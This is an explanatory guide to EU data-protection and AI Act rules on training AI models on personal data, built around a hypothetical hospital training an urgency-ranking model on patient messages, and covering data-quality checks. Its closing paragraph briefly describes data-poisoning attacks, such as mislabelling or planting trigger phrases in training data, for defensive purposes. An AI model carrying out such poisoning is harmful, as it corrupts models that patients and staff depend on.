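The GDPR requires a lawful basis for AI training, though that basis doesn't always have to be consent. The hospital needs one before its engineers copy the message archive. Because the messages are about health, its use of them must also fall under one of the exceptions to the GDPR's ban on processing special-category data. The hospital then has to check that training is compatible with the reason it collected the messages, tell patients about the plan and give them a way to object.

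The fullest guidance comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answers the Irish authority's September 2024 request for guidance on how the GDPR applies to AI models. The opinion advises regulators but is not law. It does not cover special-category data or compatible reuse, the two subjects on which the hospital most needs help.

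### Whether the data is personal

The hospital's messages are personal data even when codes replace names, and so is information about people on public web pages. In July 2026 the EDPB published its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. Web scraping is the automated collection of content from websites. According to the draft, when a dataset mixes personal and other data, the GDPR covers the personal part.

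Companies that scrape the web may not know what data they hold, because a crawler that follows every link can start from a short list of addresses and collect a large part of the internet. The EDPB accepts that this makes it hard for a company to account for its data, but doesn't excuse the company from doing so.

The hospital could avoid the problem by asking nurses to invent messages, which wouldn't be personal data if they described no real patient. If it used software to generate artificial messages from the archive, the software would have to process the real ones first, and the hospital would need a lawful basis for that.

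### Choosing among the six lawful bases

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six lawful bases, none of which ranks above the others. For the hospital, they look like this:

- Consent: possible, because the hospital can contact its patients, but they must be free to refuse and to withdraw later.
- Contract: unlikely, because the hospital can treat patients without training a model on their messages.
- Legal obligation: unlikely, unless a law requires the training.
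- Vital interests: no, because this basis is meant for emergencies, such as treating an unconscious patient.
- Public task: the natural choice for a public hospital, if the law gives it a task that covers the training.
- Legitimate interest: the natural choice for a private hospital. Public authorities can't use it for their official tasks.

Relying on consent would shrink the hospital's training data. If 40% of the 45,000 patients in the training copy agreed, 72,000 of the 180,000 messages would remain. People who are very ill or who struggle with the language may be less likely to reply, so the data would underrepresent some of the patients it is most important for the model to recognise. A patient might also feel that her care depends on saying yes, and consent given under that pressure isn't valid.

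The EDPB considers consent "most probably" unavailable to a company that scrapes the web, because the company has no contact with the people whose data it collects. Posting something publicly doesn't amount to consent to AI training, and neither does a website's failure to use robots.txt, a file that lists pages crawlers should not visit.

This is why commercial developers so often rely on legitimate interest. The EDPB published the final version of its general guidance on legitimate interest, *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), in November 2026. The guidelines warn controllers not to treat it as a last resort, but also not to choose it just because it looks less demanding than the alternatives.

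### The legitimate-interest test

A controller can rely on legitimate interest only if it has a legitimate interest, it needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and people's own interests and rights do not outweigh it. The controller must assess these three conditions and record the assessment before it starts processing the data. Suppose the hospital is private and assesses them in order.

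A legitimate interest must be lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB's example is developing a conversational agent to assist users. "Finding urgent messages sooner" should pass, while "exploring future uses of AI" probably wouldn't. Developers of general-purpose models often don't know how customers will use the models, so the EDPB advises them to state the objective of the development instead, including whether it is commercial, public or scientific.

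The hospital must show that it needs the messages. This means showing that training on them would serve its purpose and that no less intrusive method, such as training a model without personal data, would work just as well.

Suppose a model trained on invented messages finds 92% of urgent messages, and one trained on the archive finds 95%. If the hospital receives six urgent messages a day, the first model would miss about 66 more a year than the second. Training on invented messages is less intrusive but doesn't work as well, so the hospital can argue that it needs real ones.

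EU sources differ on how good the alternative has to be. A footnote in the EDPB's opinion quotes an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, who argued in a 2008 case about a government register that an alternative need only "perform adequately". By that standard, a regulator could ask whether 92% is good enough. Under the EDPB's November 2026 guidelines, the test is whether other means would work "just as effectively", which is easier for controllers to meet.

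The hospital also has to justify how much data it uses. If a model trained on 60,000 messages did as well as one trained on 180,000, the hospital wouldn't need the other 120,000. Engineers could start with a small sample and add more only while the results improve, though even the sample needs a lawful basis.

The hospital now weighs its interest against those of its patients. Patients have an interest in controlling their own words and keeping what they tell a doctor confidential. The EDPB asks regulators to consider how sensitive the data is, how many people it covers, whether they are vulnerable, and what could go wrong and how likely that is. Benefits to the people concerned count too, so the hospital can point out that patients with urgent problems would get help sooner.

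People's reasonable expectations also matter. Patients expect clinic staff to read their messages, but few would expect an engineer to train software on them. Mentioning the training in the hospital's privacy policy wouldn't be enough, because informing people about processing doesn't by itself mean they could reasonably expect it. In a 2023 ruling against Meta that the EDPB cites, the Court of Justice doubted that improving a product could outweigh users' rights, given the scale of the processing and the fact that users couldn't have expected it.

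If the balance goes against the hospital, it can add safeguards and weigh again. Only safeguards beyond what the law already requires count, so the hospital may get little credit for replacing names with codes. It could get more for some of the other measures that the EDPB suggests:

- letting anyone opt out before training, without giving a reason;
- leaving time between collecting the data and using it, so that people can exercise their rights;
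- deleting data on request even when the law doesn't require it;
- giving people a way to report that the model has repeated their data;
- publishing the balancing test.

The law firm Slaughter and May, in *AI development meets GDPR*, was unsure whether developers could carry out the recommended measures. That is a fair worry for companies that scrape the web, but the hospital has its patients' addresses and could carry out all of them. With an easy opt-out and a small, coded dataset, it would have a reasonable case for relying on legitimate interest.

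### How the test works for scraped data

Two examples in the EDPB's draft show how much a claim of legitimate interest depends on safeguards. A company that collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator, and does nothing to protect them or prevent misuse, can't rely on legitimate interest. A company training a text generator generally could if it uses only freely accessible content that people clearly chose to publish, limits what the model can memorise, restricts harmful outputs, helps people use their rights and names its sources.

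Most real projects probably fall between the two. Few large datasets contain only text that people deliberately published about themselves, since people also write about their relatives, colleagues and former partners.

The draft also makes expectations depend on the website. According to the EDPB, people can expect scraping on an open platform that warns them about it, but not on one that blocks crawlers and forbids AI training. The claim about warnings is hard to reconcile with the board's own view that information alone doesn't create an expectation. Many users never read a platform's warnings, and someone who joined ten years ago couldn't have foreseen today's models.

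Data collection can also harm people who never appear in a dataset. The EDPB warns that indiscriminate collection may make people feel watched and censor themselves, especially if a model could help identify those who wanted to write anonymously.

### The extra rule for health data

Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing special-category data unless an exception applies, even if the developer passes the legitimate-interest test. The Court of Justice has held that if someone collects a mixed dataset as a block and can't separate the items, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. A million forum posts collected this way could therefore need an exception because one of them mentions the writer's depression.

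One exception covers data that people have "manifestly" made public themselves. They must have clearly intended to make it available to the general public, so data doesn't qualify just because a crawler can reach it.

For the rest, the EDPB proposes a way out based on a 2019 ruling about search engines. The court held that the ban applied to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The board thinks this reasoning can also cover a developer that picks up sensitive data by accident, if:

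1. its processing is similar to a search engine's in the relevant ways;
2. the sensitive data is incidental and nobody meant to collect it;
3. the developer can't easily tell in advance whether sensitive data is there;
4. it takes measures to keep the data from spreading.

The measures include filtering sources beforehand, deleting sensitive data as soon as anyone finds it, testing whether attackers can extract it from the model, and monitoring outputs. The comparison with search engines is weak in one respect, because a search engine can remove a link when someone complains, while the board accepts that developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model. The board took comments on the draft EDPB guidelines until 30 October 2026, so this part may still change.

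None of this helps the hospital, which is collecting health data on purpose. It has three realistic options:

- Explicit consent from patients.
- The exception for providing care and managing health services, which requires a basis in EU or national law or a contract with a health professional, and a duty of professional secrecy.
- The exceptions for scientific research or substantial public interest, which also need a basis in law.

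Patients can't consent for other people, which complicates explicit consent, the ground that looks simplest. If one in ten of the 72,000 messages from consenting patients mentions someone else, about 7,200 do, and some will describe that person's health. The hospital would have to edit those messages or leave them out. Leaving them out would reduce the total to about 64,800, of which about 1,300 would be urgent if 2% are. This may be enough to fine-tune a model, so the hospital shouldn't rule out consent without trying it.

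The other exceptions depend heavily on national law, so the same project could be lawful in one member state and unlawful in another. The hospital group should therefore get advice for each country where it has clinics. The European Health Data Space Regulation, in force since March 2025, will let developers apply for permits to train on many kinds of health data, but mostly from March 2029.

### Using special-category data to check for bias

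A hospital may need sensitive data to check whether its system treats people fairly. If the system ranks messages from patients of one ethnic origin too low, testers can't see this directly without knowing the patients' origins. The AI Act allows such checks under strict conditions.

The organisation must first establish that other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must set technical limits on reuse, apply strong security such as pseudonymisation, and record why it needed the data. It must also limit access, sharing and storage.

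The hospital could first compare rankings by the language of each message. If urgent messages from patients who write in a second language are missed more often, the hospital has found a problem without looking up anyone's ethnic origin. If language doesn't explain the errors but staff still see a pattern in them, the hospital has a better argument for using recorded ethnic origin.

Many European hospitals don't record ethnic origin, and asking 50,000 patients about it would create a new sensitive dataset. Surveying volunteers in the test set would be less intrusive. The permission covers only finding and correcting bias, so the hospital couldn't also use origin to rank messages.

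### Reusing data collected for care

If the hospital has neither consent nor a specific law to rely on, Article 6(4) of the GDPR requires it to check whether training is compatible with care, the original purpose of the messages. It has to consider how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for people, and the safeguards.

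The link is fairly close because the system would help the same clinics answer the same kind of message. The context and sensitivity count against the hospital, since people tell doctors things they would tell nobody else. Coding the messages and limiting access to four engineers count in its favour. On balance, the hospital has an arguable case for a tool that only its own clinics use.

It would have a much weaker case if it wanted to sell the model to an insurer. The sale would have little connection to the patients' care, and the model might reveal something about them to a company with a financial interest in their health.

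The GDPR's purpose rule is more lenient for research, but a hospital building a tool for everyday use isn't doing research just because the project involves a test set. Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions* reports that in 2026 the board consulted on guidelines for research data. A hospital should read the final version before relying on the research rule.

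### Telling people and letting them object

The hospital collected the messages directly from its patients, so it must tell them about the new purpose before training starts. The GDPR has no general exception here for when informing people would take too much effort. The hospital already sends these 50,000 patients appointment reminders, so writing to them is manageable anyway.

A company that didn't get personal data directly from the people it concerns may not have to contact each of them if this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The EDPB gives two examples. A developer that collects forum posts going back 20 years, without names and from perhaps millions of people, can publish a notice instead. A developer that collects posts from a closed group of 5,000 people over the last two years, with their full names and email addresses, has to inform each of them.

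The published notice has to be specific. It should describe the kinds of data, the purpose, the lawful basis, people's rights and the crawler, and list the sources as fully as possible. The board also considers it good practice to let people search the list of scraped web addresses. The hospital could use a public notice for the relatives and colleagues patients mention in their messages, because it often has no way to contact them.

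People can object to processing based on legitimate interest or a public task, for reasons relating to their own situation. The controller must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests. A patient who fears that a colleague at the clinic might recognise her story would have a good reason to object. If the hospital offers an unconditional opt-out, she doesn't have to give a reason.

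The right to object is more useful if the hospital notifies patients before training. If 3% of the patients in the training copy object at that point, the hospital removes about 5,400 messages, which should make little difference to the model. If they object after training, the hospital may have to choose between retraining the model and arguing with each patient about whether it still contains her data.

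### Models that someone trained unlawfully

A regulator that finds a model was trained unlawfully can impose a fine, restrict the processing or order the controller to delete data. According to the EDPB, it can even order the deletion of the whole dataset or the model itself, if that is proportionate. The regulator should consider the risk to people, the seriousness of the breach, and whether a milder remedy such as retraining would be enough.

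The effect on later use depends on whether personal data remains in the model and who uses it:

- If the organisation that trained the model also uses it, and personal data remains inside, the regulator decides case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful. A controller that relies on legitimate interest for the later use has to include the breach in its balancing test.
- If another organisation uses such a model, it should have checked whether the developer trained it lawfully. It should look at where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a breach. How thorough the check must be depends on the risks of the later use.
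- If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation, and the earlier breach shouldn't affect later use. The user still needs a lawful basis for any new personal data it puts in.

The second case matters to the hospital because its supplier hasn't documented the original model's training data. The hospital could search for regulators' decisions against the supplier, ask whether any of the data came from a leak, and keep a record of what it finds. Providers of high-risk systems will also have to declare that their systems comply with EU data-protection law, but the EDPB doesn't treat this declaration as conclusive.

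Under the rule for anonymous models, a company could collect data unlawfully, train a model on it, make the model anonymous and keep the benefit. Regulators can still punish the original breach, but the fine may be less than the model earns. However, destroying a useful model that reveals nothing about anyone wouldn't give people back their privacy.

National law can be stricter. The opinion cites Italy's data protection code, which bans anyone from using data processed in breach of the rules.

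### Meta, OpenAI and X

The Higher Regional Court of Cologne ruled on 23 May 2025 that Meta could train its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. A consumer association had asked for an injunction a few days before the training was due to start. After a preliminary review, the court found that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective, less intrusive alternative. It took into account that search engines could already find the posts, that Meta was removing direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, and that users could object or make their posts private.

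The court also considered posts that contained sensitive facts about other people. Drawing on the search-engine ruling, it reasoned that the ban would apply to such facts once the person concerned asked Meta to remove them. The EDPB's 2026 draft is stricter and would require developers to filter and delete sensitive data without waiting for a request.

The Cologne ruling is final as an interim decision, but it doesn't bind other courts, and full proceedings with more evidence could end differently. It also offers little support for the hospital's plan, because patients' messages were never public.

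The Italian case against OpenAI has so far settled even less. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, fined the company €15 million for training ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate lawful basis and for failing to inform people properly. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) called it the first generative-AI fine under the GDPR. On 18 March 2026, the Court of Rome annulled the fine and an order to run a public information campaign.

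According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*, the court annulled the fine almost entirely on one procedural point, which also affects how regulators handle cross-border cases. The annulment therefore doesn't show that the training was lawful. A commentator for the Cross-Border Data Forum, writing before the court published its reasons, questioned the size of the fine but thought the underlying breaches were "difficult to contest on the merits". Unless a higher court restores the fine, OpenAI owes nothing, and nobody can cite the case as a ruling on legitimate interest.

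The Irish authority took X to court in August 2024 over its use of Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop using posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August, and the case ended in September without a ruling on the law. The authority asked the EDPB for its opinion on AI models the day the case ended, and opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025.

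These cases leave open the main question of whether legitimate interest can justify training a large model. The only court to examine it did so in a few days, and the EU's Court of Justice has yet to rule on it.

### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend several EU digital laws, including the GDPR. A new Article 88c in the GDPR would name legitimate interest as a possible basis for developing and operating AI. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information wouldn't count as personal for an organisation that couldn't identify the person.

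Member states went back and forth on this. An early compromise in the Council removed the new definition, a change that the digital-rights network EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By April 2026 governments also opposed the AI article, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the idea was dead. But the position that the Council agreed on 21 October 2026 includes the AI article as Article 88bis.

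| | GDPR now | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest for AI | Possible, but the text doesn't mention AI | Named in Article 88c | Named in Article 88bis |
| Right to object | Conditional | Unconditional for AI under Article 88c | The existing, conditional right |
| Sensitive data left in training data by accident | No specific exception | New exception | Narrow exception, with a duty to delete the data or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of outputs |
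| Definition of personal data | Any information about an identifiable person | Narrower | Unchanged, with a new article on pseudonymised data |

*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the new article on pseudonymised data brings back part of what the Commission wanted. Coded data wouldn't be personal data for an outside recipient that couldn't identify anyone from it. Processors would remain under the GDPR, so the hospital's cloud company would gain nothing. An independent company that received the coded messages for its own product might benefit, but it would struggle to show that it couldn't identify the patients, because AI agents can already work out who wrote some texts for a few dollars each.

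None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position and that the European Parliament should agree on its own position in February 2027. Parliament, Council and Commission then have to negotiate a common text.

### The case for the changes and noyb's case against

Supporters argue that the law should be clear and cheaper to follow. Developers already rely on legitimate interest, but they can't be sure a court will agree, and the three cases above show how long an answer can take. White reports that Irish ministers, whose government chaired the talks, expect lower compliance costs and more innovation. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* that the promised savings come to €5 billion by 2029 across all of the package's changes, not just those on AI.

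The EU's data-protection authorities rejected the narrower definition of personal data, but Agence Europe reports that they favoured the AI article if legislators added safeguards.

Some supporters of reform think the Council did too little. In June, when the Council's draft left out the AI article, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that much of the reform had moved into the law's non-binding preamble and future EDPB guidance, so companies would still depend on regulators' interpretations.

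According to noyb, the October text would make almost any use of personal data lawful "in the context of AI". The group makes four main points:

- The article would cover people who have never been customers of an AI company, and chats and posts from decades ago.
- Nobody would have to ask for their consent.
- The safeguards are empty, because they only refer to duties that already apply.
- The largest American companies would benefit most, because they hold the most data and have the most money to use it.

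The third point is convincing. If the article merely repeats the existing right to object, people get nothing in return for the clearer permission it gives companies. The Commission's original version was better for people in this respect because it included an unconditional right to object.

The claim that processing would automatically become lawful goes too far. Cornelißen and Rudl both say the article still rests on the ordinary legitimate-interest rule, and Cornelißen points out that the balancing test therefore still applies. A company that scraped children's health forums without safeguards could still fail that test. But noyb may be right about the practical effect, since a regulator would find it harder to rule against AI training once the law names it as a legitimate purpose.

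noyb also writes that Germany supported the change, while Rudl has Germany voting against the whole position. Both could be true if Germany liked the AI article but objected to other parts. Cornelißen mentions its concerns about trade secrets, and Rudl its wish for a prior study of how new cookie rules would affect business.

The amendments would do little to help the hospital, which is held back by the ban on processing health data. The Council's exception covers only sensitive data that a developer didn't mean to collect.

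### Public data and consent outside the EU

Other countries have different rules on whether a company may train a model on publicly available personal data without asking the people concerned. The table gives the date of each country's rules. Several of these countries are revising their laws, so a developer should check for later changes.

| Place | Rules and their dates | Without consent? | Main limits |
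|---|---|---|---|
| UK | UK GDPR, amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025; regulator's expectations for AI developers, October 2026 | Yes, if the company passes a legitimate-interest test | Separate condition for special-category data; right to object |
| United States, federal | No general privacy statute as of 2025; Federal Trade Commission Act (1914) | Generally yes | Ban on unfair or deceptive practices; stricter rules for children's and medical data; some state laws, such as Illinois's on face scans (2008) |
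| California | Consumer Privacy Act (2018), as amended up to 2025 | Generally yes, because the law excludes "publicly available" information | The exclusion doesn't cover biometric data collected without a person's knowledge; from 2026 developers must publish a summary of their training data |
| China | Personal Information Protection Law (2021); interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Yes, within a "reasonable scope" | People can refuse; consent needed if the effect on their rights is significant |
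| Japan | Act on the Protection of Personal Information, version in force since 2022 | Generally yes, if the company announces its purpose | Consent needed for sensitive data, with exceptions for some published data |
| South Korea | Personal Information Protection Act, as amended in 2023; regulator's guide to public data in AI, July 2024 | Yes, on the basis of legitimate interest | The company's interest must clearly outweigh the person's |
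| Brazil | General Data Protection Law (2018, in force since 2020) | Possibly, on the basis of legitimate interest | The company must respect the purpose and good faith behind the original publication |
| India | Digital Personal Data Protection Act (2023); rules of November 2025 | Yes, if the person made the data public or the law required its publication | Other public data falls under the Act, whose main duties start in May 2027 under the 2025 rules |

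None of these places requires consent for all public data. The UK, South Korea and Brazil come closest to the EU, because companies there must weigh their interests against people's rights. Jameson's *Mind the gap* finds that the UK regulator's October 2026 expectations broadly match the EDPB's but differ on documentation and special-category data.

Such a test can have consequences. Brazil's data-protection authority stopped Meta from training on Brazilians' posts in July 2024, and lifted the ban at the end of August after the company agreed to inform users better and make it easier for them to object.

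California and India instead leave much public data outside their privacy laws. A company using that data may not have to weigh anyone's interests, and people may have no right under those laws to object, so the definition of "public" is very important.

Suppose a woman writes about her diabetes on an open blog. In India, the Act does not cover her post. In Japan, a company can collect it without consent because she published it herself. In the EU, the exception for data that people have manifestly made public would probably apply, though the company would still need a lawful basis.

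Now suppose her sister wrote the post. The Indian Act would apply once its main duties take effect, and since India has no general legitimate-interest basis, the company would usually need the woman's consent. Japan would normally require consent too. In the EU, the exception would no longer apply, and the company would have to show it had picked up the information by accident. In California, the post could still count as publicly available if the woman had told her sister without restricting who else could know.

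## Checking the quality and integrity of data

Even if the hospital has a lawful basis for training on its message archive, the archive may not be good enough to train on. A small share of wrong labels can do a lot of damage. If staff had wrongly marked 3% of the non-urgent messages as urgent, most of the archive's urgent labels would be wrong. The hospital should find such errors before training, and then make sure nobody changes the data without leaving a record.

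### Quality for a purpose

The same data can be good enough for one use and not for another. A patient's 2019 message about chest pain can still help a model learn what an urgent message looks like, but using it to draft a reply about her health today would be dangerous.

The table applies six common criteria to the hospital. The definitions of accuracy, completeness, consistency and timeliness follow *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (Jung, Restat and colleagues, 2026).

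| Criterion | Meaning | A question for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data has a bearing on the task | Do appointment confirmations help a model recognise urgency? |
| Representativeness | The data reflects the people and situations the system will deal with | Are there enough messages from patients who write in a second language? |
| Accuracy | The data matches the facts | Were the messages with an urgent label really urgent? |
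| Completeness | No expected values or records are missing | Does every message have a label? |
| Consistency | The data doesn't contradict itself | Do all clinics mean the same thing by "urgent"? |
| Timeliness | The data becomes available soon enough after the event | Does a blood test reach the patient's record before the system drafts a reply? |

Jung and colleagues distinguish timeliness from currentness, which means data is the right age. A blood test from 2019 that was added to the record within an hour was timely, but it isn't current.

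Gaps can be hard to interpret. Wang, Irion and colleagues point out in *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (2026) that a missing zero in a medical dataset may mean a healthy reading or a data entry mistake. The criteria can also conflict. Deleting every unlabelled message would make the hospital's archive more complete, but it might remove most of the messages from one busy clinic.

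### What Article 10 of the AI Act requires

Article 10 of the AI Act sets quality rules for the data used to train a high-risk system's model, adjust it during development (validation) and test it. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, these datasets must be relevant and representative enough for the system's intended purpose. They must also be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible". Their statistical properties must suit the groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used, and the datasets must take account of the place and setting of that use. A provider can meet these criteria by combining several datasets, so the hospital could fill a gap in one clinic's messages with messages from another.

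The article also lists what a provider's data governance must cover:

- design choices;
- how the provider collected the data, where it came from and, for personal data, why someone first collected it;
- preparation, such as labelling, cleaning and updating;
- assumptions about what the data measures;
- whether enough suitable data is available;
- biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination;
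- measures to find, prevent and reduce those biases;
- gaps that stand in the way of compliance, and how to deal with them.

Assumptions about what data means are easy to overlook. The hospital may assume that an urgent label means the patient was seriously ill, when the receptionist added it because the patient had already phoned twice. A model trained on such labels would partly learn to predict which patients complain most.

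Article 10 also calls for particular attention to bias where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. This could happen if the hospital retrained its model every three months on labels that staff had chosen after seeing the system's ranking. If the system wrongly ranked a patient low, staff might label the case non-urgent, and the model would then be trained on that error. Staff could prevent this by labelling some messages without seeing the ranking.

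The Commission's summary of the article is stricter than the law because it omits the law's qualification and says that high-risk systems must use datasets that are "free of errors", though the page notes that its summaries aren't binding. The article sets no maximum error rate, so a provider has to choose one and be able to defend it. Recital 67, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*, makes clear that the criteria also apply to labels. For systems that involve no training, such as hand-written rules, the criteria apply only to the test data.

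### How ISO/IEC 5259 turns criteria into measures

The ISO/IEC 5259 standards help an organisation quantify such criteria. Part 1 covers terminology. Part 2 contains the measures, and its European edition, ISO/IEC (2025), has 23 quality characteristics. Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality, and Part 4 describes a process for achieving it, including how to organise labelling.

As Jung and colleagues explain, most of the measures are simple ratios:

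X = A / B,

where B is the number of items that ought to meet a requirement and A is the number that do. If 199,000 of the hospital's 200,000 messages have a label, label completeness is 0.995.

Accuracy is harder to measure, because someone has to decide which values are accurate. The standard's measure of "syntactic accuracy" counts the syntactically accurate values but doesn't specify how to identify them. Jung and colleagues therefore sorted the measures into three groups. Software can calculate some from the data alone, such as label completeness. Others, including most accuracy measures, also need clean reference data or settings chosen by an expert. The rest, including representativeness, depend on human judgement.

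The researchers wrote software for 20 of the measures and tested it by deliberately damaging a table of 1,000 rows. In one test, they replaced half the values in each affected column with other values from the same column. Completeness didn't change. Syntactic accuracy fell by only 0.004, because every value was still on the list of permitted ones. "Semantic accuracy", for which a language model judged whether each value was right for its row, fell by 0.567.

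Wrong urgency labels are errors of this kind, since "urgent" is a permitted value whether or not the message is urgent. The hospital's archive could therefore score highly on completeness and format even if its labels were useless. A language model could help look for suspicious labels, but *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) notes that models acting as judges have their own biases, so nurses would still need to check a sample.

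Good scores don't yet give a provider a legal presumption of compliance with Article 10. European standards bodies adopted Part 2 in May 2025, but they are also writing a separate standard on the quality and governance of AI datasets, prEN 18284. It will define measures for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to the German standards body DIN. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, still listed the standard as under development in July 2026.

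### Accurate records and accurate models

The GDPR's accuracy principle protects the person the data describes. If a patient's record lists a blood thinner she no longer takes, the record is wrong about her, even if the error makes no difference to any model.

Statistical accuracy is how often a model's outputs are right. One wrong record among 50,000 patients will hardly affect it, and a model that is right 95% of the time can still be wrong about a particular patient. The hospital has to keep both its records and its model's outputs accurate, because neither guarantees the other.

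The UCI Heart Disease data, which researchers collected at four centres in the 1980s, has become a standard dataset for teaching machine learning. In *Typical Angina, Reversed*, Pattabhi (2026) found that its documentation lists the codes for chest pain in reverse order. Patients with typical angina, the kind of chest pain that most strongly suggests heart disease, appear under the code for "asymptomatic".

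The error made almost no difference to conventional models. Pattabhi trained them with the codes as stored and again with the codes corrected, and logistic regression made identical predictions. These models only need each code to mean the same thing throughout, so a wrong name doesn't matter.

The names misled people who read them. Of 32 papers that said how a named type of chest pain affected risk, 25 got the direction wrong. Pattabhi attributes 22 of these mistakes to the documentation, and nine of those 22 papers gave a medical explanation for the false result.

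Language models also read the names attached to the data. Pattabhi gave three small models each patient's age, sex and type of chest pain, and asked about heart disease. One model scored 0.458 with the wrong names and 0.789 with the right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The effect was much smaller when the models received all 13 facts about each patient. The hospital's system also reads patients' records as text, so a wrong entry in a record could directly affect a reply.

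The hospital should also label the system's rankings as predictions when it stores them, and include the date and model version. Otherwise a doctor who later finds "not urgent" in a patient's record might mistake it for a nurse's judgement.

### The hospital's urgent labels

Suppose 4,000 of the 200,000 messages are truly urgent, and staff labelled all of these correctly. Of the other 196,000, they wrongly labelled 3% as urgent:

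- wrong urgent labels: 0.03 × 196,000 = 5,880;
- all urgent labels: 4,000 + 5,880 = 9,880;
- share of urgent labels that are wrong: 5,880 / 9,880 ≈ 60%.

Yet only 3% of all labels are wrong. The two figures differ so much because there are 49 non-urgent messages for every urgent one, so even a low error rate among the non-urgent messages produces more false urgent labels than real ones. For fewer than 10% of the urgent labels to be wrong, staff could have mislabelled at most 444 of the non-urgent messages, or about 0.2% of them.

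The errors would also make the test results misleading. If the 20,000 messages in the test set have the same proportions, 400 are truly urgent and another 588 are wrongly labelled urgent. A perfect system would pick out the 400 and appear to miss the 588, so it would seem to find only 40% of urgent messages. Engineers might then adjust it until it repeated the staff's mistakes.

How much these errors matter depends on what the system is for. With 300 messages a day, a system that copied the errors would mark about 15 as urgent instead of 6, and the clinics could probably cope. Labelling urgent messages as non-urgent would be a much rarer error but a more dangerous one. If staff had missed 3% of the urgent messages, only 120 labels would be wrong, or 0.06% of the archive, but each would teach the model to leave an urgent message waiting.

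### A check before training

The hospital can check its labels in five steps.

1. **Sample.** A random sample of 1,000 messages would include only about 49 with an urgent label. It's better to sample the two groups separately, for example 500 messages with an urgent label and 1,000 without.
2. **Relabel.** Two nurses judge each message without seeing the old label or each other's answer, and a doctor settles disagreements.
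3. **Compare groups.** Staff compare error rates and numbers of messages by clinic, age group and language.
4. **Record gaps.** Staff write down what is missing or doubtful and what they will do about it.
5. **Decide.** Managers compare the results with limits that they set before the check, and either go ahead, correct the data or stop.

In the example, the nurses would reject about 300 of the 500 urgent labels, or 60%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points, which is more than precise enough to reveal the problem.

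Ruling out missed emergencies requires a larger sample. If the nurses read 1,000 messages without an urgent label and found none that were urgent, up to 0.3% of all messages without that label could still be urgent, at 95% confidence. That would be about 570 messages, or one in eight of all the urgent ones. Reading 5,000 and finding none would lower the limit to about 114.

The hospital should also measure how far the nurses' agreement exceeds chance. Two nurses who each marked a random 2% of ordinary messages as urgent would agree on 96% of them, because both would mark most messages as non-urgent.

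Small groups can be a problem even when the labels are right. If 6% of messages come from patients who write in a second language, the test set has about 1,200 of their messages, of which only 24 are urgent. If the system found 95% of their urgent messages, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points, too wide to show whether it served these patients as well as others. The hospital could move more of these patients, with all their messages, from the training copy to the test set.

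Suppose managers had decided not to train a model if more than 10% of the urgent labels were wrong. The archive fails that test by a wide margin, but the hospital could recheck just the 9,880 urgent labels, which contain most of the known errors. At a minute per message, this would take each nurse about 165 hours, compared with more than 3,300 hours each to relabel the whole archive.

### Keeping the corrected data intact

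Once the nurses have corrected the labels, the hospital has to make sure that the engineers use that version and that nobody alters it. Four kinds of record help:

- A provenance record shows where the data came from, on what terms, and what people did to it.
- Version control keeps every version of the data, with who changed it, when and why.
- A checksum is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single letter produces a different code.
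- A datasheet describes what a dataset contains, how someone collected it, what it is for and what is wrong with it.

Suppose an engineer's script sorts the messages by date but leaves the labels in their old order. Simple quality checks would find nothing wrong, because every message still has a permitted label and the number of urgent labels is unchanged. But the file's checksum would no longer match the one from the day the nurses finished labeling, and staff could trace the change to the script through the version history.

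A checksum only shows that a file has changed, not whether the change was wrong. It's also useless against someone who can replace both the file and the checksum, so the hospital should keep the checksums where the engineers can't edit them.

A checksum would not have caught the error in the heart data either, because the patients' codes could stay the same while their documentation was wrong. The wrong names were already in use by 1990. Pattabhi found the error through provenance, by comparing the data with a table in the original 1986 study. None of the table's 16 figures matched under the documented names, but 15 matched when the order was reversed.

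By then the wrong names had spread to other collections, including two popular copies on the data-sharing site Kaggle that together had about 400,000 downloads. Another copy had 1,025 rows but only 302 different patients. Splitting that copy at random would probably have put the same patients in both the training and test data, which makes a model look better than it is.

Tampering can be harder to detect than accidental errors. In a "poisoning" attack, someone adds or changes training data to make a model misbehave. For example, a staff member could mark one doctor's patients as non-urgent, or an outsider could send the clinics many messages containing an unusual phrase, hoping the hospital would train on them. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) outlines a draft European data standard with separate sections on poisoned data and poisoned labels.

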